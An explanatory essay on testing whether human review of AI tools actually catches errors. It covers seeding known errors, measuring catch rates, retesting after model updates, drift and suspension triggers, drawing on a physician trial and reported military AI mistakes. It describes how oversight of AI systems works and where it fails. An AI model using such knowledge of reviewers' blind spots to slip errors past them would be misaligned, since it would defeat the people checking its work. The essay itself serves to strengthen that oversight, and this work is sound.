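The legal department now has rules, a review procedure and time set aside for checking, but neither these nor a log of approvals shows what share of the errors the lawyers catch. Suppose two lawyers each check 200 summaries and correctly reject five. If one batch contained five faulty summaries and the other contained 20, the first lawyer caught them all and the second missed 15, but their logs would look the same.

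A person can approve every decision and still add little. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts a report by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* about Lavender, an AI system that picked bombing targets early in the Gaza war. According to the report, military personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for its choices, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) calls an untested review step "a signature" and suggests that executives who rely on human oversight place known errors in the work under review and measure how often reviewers catch them.

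### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake placed among real outputs to test whether overseers catch it. Airports test baggage screeners the same way: an X-ray machine inserts a picture of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it.

The catch rate is the share of seeded errors that the overseer notices. It means little without the false alarm rate, the share of correct outputs she marks as wrong, because someone who rejects everything catches every error. The test should also record wrong corrections, where she changes a correct output to a wrong one or replaces one error with another. It should record how long each check took, since a catch rate measured at 15 minutes per summary won't hold at five.

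Suppose the department mixes 50 wrong summaries and 200 right ones from its earlier tests into the lawyers' queue. The lawyers catch 35 of the 50 wrong ones, or 70%, with a plausible range of about 56% to 81%. That range is too wide to decide whether lawyers should check the tool's summaries of amended contracts or write them from scratch. On the department's earlier cost figures, checking is better only if the lawyers catch and correct at least 62% of the errors. If the department used 200 wrong summaries instead and the lawyers caught 140, the range would narrow to about 63% to 76%, just enough to decide between the two.

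A reviewer can notice an error and still fail to correct it. If the lawyers replaced three of the 35 wrong terms with other wrong terms, they corrected 32, and the department should use 64% in its review rule.

Suppose the lawyers mark eight of the 200 correct summaries as wrong. After rereading the contract, they realise their mistake on six but change the other two to something false. They have spoiled 1% of the correct summaries, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 3.6%. At the low end, it would be worth checking even ordinary contracts without amendments, but at the high end, checking them would do more harm than good.

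### Choosing the errors to seed

A single catch rate can hide large differences between kinds of error. Suppose the 50 seeded errors were of three kinds.

| Error | Seeded | Caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A term that an amendment replaced | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| A misread digit | 15 | 12 | 80% |
| A missing liability cap | 15 | 5 | 33% |

If missing caps make up 60% of the tool's real errors and the other two kinds make up 20% each, the lawyers catch about 54% of real errors, not 70%. Seeded errors therefore have to resemble the tool's real failures in kind and proportion, or the department has to reweight the results.

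The best source of seeds is the tool's own mistakes. The department's two rounds of testing produced 57 wrong summaries, enough for 50 seeds, as long as they go to lawyers who did not grade them. A colleague who invents errors will probably produce misspelled names and impossible dates, which are easier to catch than a fluent sentence that gives the wrong notice period. If the department has to invent some errors, it should copy the kinds on its failure map and ask someone who has not seen the invented errors to try to pick them out by style alone.

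The frequency of errors also matters, because people who rarely find one tend to look less carefully. About 12% of the summaries in the lawyers' queue are already wrong, and the seeded errors would raise this to 13% or 14%, which nobody is likely to notice. In a queue where 1% are wrong, seeding 50 errors among 2,000 summaries would more than triple the rate and could make the lawyers unusually alert. The department could spread the seeded errors over several months instead.

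Even well-chosen seeds only measure how well people catch known failures. To find unknown ones, a second lawyer still has to grade a random sample of the summaries the first has approved.

### The limits of seeding live work

A seeded error that the overseer misses must not reach anyone who might act on it. In the legal department this is fairly easy, because the seeded summaries describe old contracts and software can remove them from the queue after the review. A hospital should not put a false finding into a current patient's record, since another doctor may read it before anyone removes it. It can use scans from past patients whose diagnosis is now certain, though reading them still takes time away from patients who are waiting. For an agent that sends notices, the test should run in a copy of the system that can't send real email.

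The test also costs time. At 15 minutes each, the 250 extra summaries take 62.5 hours, an eighth of the lawyers' 500 hours.

People who discover that their employer has been planting errors may feel tricked, and some will start rejecting anything doubtful to protect themselves. The department should tell the lawyers that it plants errors and why, though not when, and show them afterwards what they missed. It should not rank them on the results, because each of the five lawyers sees only about ten of the 50 errors. Two lawyers who both catch 70% in the long run could easily catch five and nine of their ten.

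Where seeding is impossible, two people can check the same outputs separately. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The first person found 12 of the second person's 15, or 80%, which suggests that her 20 errors are about 80% of the total, and that the total is about 25. Together they found 23, so both probably missed about two. This calculation assumes that the two people's misses are unrelated. Some errors are hard for everybody to spot, so the true number of misses is probably higher.

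### Physicians and a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a randomised trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 November 2026, tested whether doctors notice when an AI tool breaks down. According to Neely, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help while the researchers lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally 0%. In the last block of cases, they also mismatched the audio and visual cues.

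The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) volunteered that the AI had got worse. When the researchers asked directly, 18 (37.5%) said so.

The AI was wrong on every case in the last block, so the physicians had to disagree with it to answer correctly. They got 58% of those cases right, so they disagreed with it in at least 58%. When the AI was 90% reliable, they disagreed with it in at most about 29% of cases, because they got 19% wrong, the AI got 10% wrong, and a disagreement means at least one of them was wrong. They therefore disagreed with the AI at least twice as often by the end, yet most of them did not report that it had deteriorated. People can apparently reject many of a tool's answers without concluding that it has broken.

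That is a good reason to have software count disagreements. Neely notes that the researchers favour controls at the level of the organisation, which can see patterns across thousands of decisions that no single reviewer could. A rising count can't show whether the tool or the reviewers have changed, but it can prompt someone to check.

One group of physicians formed their own view before they saw the AI's answer, a form of cognitive forcing. They did no better for it, and in the last block they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With only 48 physicians, chance may explain part of that gap, and other forcing steps have reduced over-reliance in other experiments. Still, the legal department's procedure has a similar step, in which lawyers write down the main terms before they open the summary, and the department can't assume that it helps.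 It could test the step by seeding errors in reviews with and without it. To detect a rise in the catch rate from 70% to 80%, it would need roughly 290 seeded errors for each version.

The trial tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory task, and 38% of participants were still in training. The researchers call their results initial evidence. Judging the 58% accuracy also requires knowing how well these physicians would do without AI, and the mismatched cues may have made the last cases harder to diagnose with or without it.

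The AI also failed more abruptly than most tools do in practice. Neely lists this as a limitation of the study, but it seems to make the result more worrying, because a gradual failure should be harder to notice than a sudden one. He doubts that a credit officer or a junior lawyer who approves an agent's work fifty times a day would do better than physicians who knew they were in an experiment. He may be right, although someone who can open the contract and find the clause has a better way to check than a physician listening to an ambiguous heart sound.

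### Updates that make a better tool harder to oversee

An update can also suddenly change where a tool fails, even if it makes the tool more accurate overall. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will return to hospital. The AI is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, so she now trusts it on the patients it gets wrong.

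In one experiment, people recruited online played a game in which they sorted objects into defective and sound ones, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They earned 4 cents for accepting right advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice. They could also have the answer computed for them, which was always right but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so someone who accepted all its advice would break even on average. To make money, players had to learn where Marvin failed, for instance on blue squares.

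Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some players, the update only removed errors, so Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. For others, it introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right. The first group did better after the update. The second group did worse than players whose Marvin was never updated, because they had learned its old weak spots and now had to learn new ones. But someone who accepted all of Marvin's advice would have gained an average of one cent per object from the same update.

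Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They trained simple classifiers to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set improved every classifier, but the compatibility scores ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. Most updates are much smaller than a jump from 200 examples to 5,000, so a typical supplier's scores would probably be higher. Penalising new errors during training raised compatibility, at first with little loss of accuracy, but only the developer can do that.

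The same thing can happen to the legal department. Its current tool gets 22% of amended contracts wrong and 2.5% of the others. Suppose an update changes these rates to 5% and 4%. The lawyers still check all 1,000 amended contracts and 1,000 of the other 9,000, and catch 70% of the errors in them.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in all 10,000 summaries | 445 | 410 |
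| Errors in the 2,000 that lawyers check | 245 | 90 |
| Errors that the lawyers catch | 172 | 63 |
| Errors that get through | 273 | 347 |

The new version of the tool makes fewer errors, but more of them reach the people who use the summaries, because the lawyers are still checking the contracts where the old version failed.

### Regressions in language models

Recent studies have found the same effect in language models. A negative flip is a case that a model got right before an update but gets wrong after it. The negative flip rate is the share of previously right cases that become negative flips, which equals 1 minus the compatibility score.

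*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. When Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite replaced version 3.1, its judgements were more accurate overall, but it got wrong 5.7% of the cases that the old version had judged correctly. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 nearly doubled accuracy, but the new version got wrong 6.7% of the cases that the old one had judged correctly. In nearly all of the model families, more judgements flipped between versions when the instructions made the models follow a rigid series of steps, possibly because a small change at one step can alter the final answer.

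Going back to the old version can be worse. For example, returning from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3 would lose 21.8% of the newer model's correct judgements. An organisation that has used an update for some months should therefore test a rollback as carefully as it would test a new version.

It would help to know in advance which correct answers will become wrong after an update. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs in six updates to small open-weight models. In one example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor chose the howler monkey. Such errors were not limited to questions that were hard for the old model. The new model's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, adding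 a measure of how differently the two versions rated the same answer helped more often. No signal was best for every update, and combining several rarely did better than using the best one.

Sheng and Lu suggest sending the riskiest cases back to the old model and show that this can work in principle. But most of their signals require access to a model's internals, and they did not test models that reason at length before answering. A customer who uses a commercial model over the internet usually has to find the flips by running both versions on cases with known answers.

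### Retesting after an update

The department should ask its supplier for notice of every update and, if possible, for a period in which both the old and new versions are available. It also needs to retest when someone changes the tool's instructions or settings, or the software that scans the contracts. It can then proceed as follows.

1. Run both versions on a fixed set of contracts with known answers.
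2. Run the old version a second time, to see how many answers change with no update at all.
3. List every case that flipped from right to wrong, and have a lawyer look for what those cases have in common.
4. Test both versions on fresh contracts from recent work, with extra cases of any type that appears on the list.
5. Update the failure map, the overseers' rules and the choice of which contracts to check.
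6. Tell the lawyers what has changed, then seed some of the new version's errors to see whether they catch them.

The fixed set might be the 900 contracts from the two earlier rounds of testing, 57 of which the old version got wrong.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 823 | 20 |
| Old version wrong | 35 | 22 |

The number of errors falls from 57 to 42, but 20 of the 42 are new. If a second run of the old version makes errors in six of the 843 summaries it first got right, ordinary variation could account for about six of the 20. The lawyers should still read all 20. If 15 of them are summaries of long contracts without amendments, for example, the department has a suspected pattern to test, and its lawyers mostly don't check those documents.

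The 35 improvements matter too. If the new version handles amendments well, a rule that sends every amended contract to a lawyer may now waste most of her time.

Fresh cases are necessary because a fixed set goes out of date. The company's contracts change, and people who choose settings or instructions based on results from the same 900 contracts will gradually fit the tool to those contracts. Some suppliers update a tool without telling anyone. Running 50 contracts from the fixed set through the tool every week would reveal a large change but not a small one.

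### Drift, incidents and near misses

A tool's overall error rate can rise without any change to the tool if the mix of cases changes. Suppose the tool makes errors on 20% of Portuguese contracts and 5% of all others, and the company buys a firm in Brazil. If Portuguese contracts grow from 1% of the total to 10%, the overall error rate rises from 5.15% to 6.5%. The department can count each month's contracts by language, type, length and source to anticipate such a rise without grading any of the tool's work.

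Other changes do not affect these counts. For example, a new law may invalidate a standard clause and make a previously correct summary misleading. Only grading samples of current work will reveal this. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a similar proposal for medicine, in which a scholar named Price wants regulators to evaluate AI with minimal oversight by clinicians. Experts would then spot-check products on the market or audit random samples over time.

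An incident log should record the output, the source document, the tool's version, the harm, who noticed the error and how. It should also include near misses, which are errors that someone caught before they did harm. Near misses usually far outnumber incidents, and each one shows which safeguards the error got past and which one stopped it. Oversight worked if the planned review caught the error, as when a lawyer corrects a wrong renewal date. If the review misses the date and a salesperson happens to remember the right one a week later, the log should count the case as a failure of oversight, even though nobody lost any money.

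The overseers' performance can also drift. If the lawyers reject fewer summaries this quarter than last, either the tool has improved or they are paying less attention. The department can find out which by running another round of seeded errors.

### When to suspend the tool

People are reluctant to switch off a tool that everyone relies on, so the department should decide beforehand what would make it switch the tool off. The triggers might look like this.

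| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| An uncaught error causes serious loss | Stop using the tool for that type of contract |
| Lawyers find 10 or more errors in 300 random low-risk contracts | Check every summary until the retest is complete |
| Lawyers catch 27 or fewer of 50 seeded errors | Stop relying on review and find out why |
| The supplier changes the tool without notice | Hold new summaries until the fixed set has been run |
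| A type of contract that nobody has tested passes 5% of the total | Have lawyers summarise that type themselves |

The trigger is 10 errors found in the random checks. If the error rate on low-risk contracts is still 2.5%, chance alone would set it off about 4% of the time. If the rate has risen to 6%, it would go off about 80% of the time. A lower trigger would miss fewer real problems but cause more false alarms.

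Each trigger needs a named person who can act on it without asking the people waiting for the summaries. The plan should also cover what happens to recent summaries that nobody checked, how the work gets done in the meantime, and what test the tool must pass before it returns. Most of these actions restrict the tool without switching it off, which makes people more likely to take them.

### The mistaken report about a Chinese ship

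On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that, despite several human checks, a false intelligence report had nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran. CNN cited four anonymous sources.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst used AI again to write this up in the usual format for intelligence reports, and the report circulated within the military. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were in the air.

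According to CNN, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials "dug deeper into the report" only just before the planned operation. They then discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source said the report "almost started a war".

A human check worked because officials went back to the underlying intelligence instead of rereading the report, and it may have prevented a disaster. But by then the analyst had accepted the chatbot's answer, and the people who received the report and planned the operation had acted on it. The report's standard format probably made this more likely, because it didn't show readers that a chatbot had supplied the central claim.

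It is less clear whether the last check was part of the system or just luck. Keating points out that CNN did not report exactly how the analyst used AI or how the error was discovered. If the rules required someone to examine the sources before any boarding, the oversight worked, though very late. But if an official examined them only out of curiosity, the next false report might get through. Schuler adds that, according to CNN, the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

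Keating calls the episode an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible because the evidence that exposed the error seems to have been available all along, but nobody has said publicly what the analyst saw or how carefully they looked. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told him that there have always been bad intelligence officers who failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see the source.

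The account also rests on anonymous sources. US Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Three senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate, but IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish what happened.

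Their letter also mentions a strike on Minab, Iran, where reports suggest that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data. The strike hit an elementary school and killed more than 150 people, mostly children, on a day when US forces struck 1,000 targets. Keating writes that outdated data was the likely cause, and that questions remain about the role of Maven, the military's AI command system. Someone who approves a target by reading the system's recommendation can't see that a record behind it is years old. Maven's maker, Palantir, has since changed the system to review its underlying intelligence again before recommending a target.

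In both cases, a reviewer needed to know where the central claim came from and how old it was. A report can carry that information by labeling every statement that an AI supplied and linking to its source. The label has to remain when someone reformats the text. A military could also plant errors in exercises, but not in live operations. For example, it could put a false cargo identification into a practice report and record who stops it, at what stage, and whether they had to open the original intelligence to do so.
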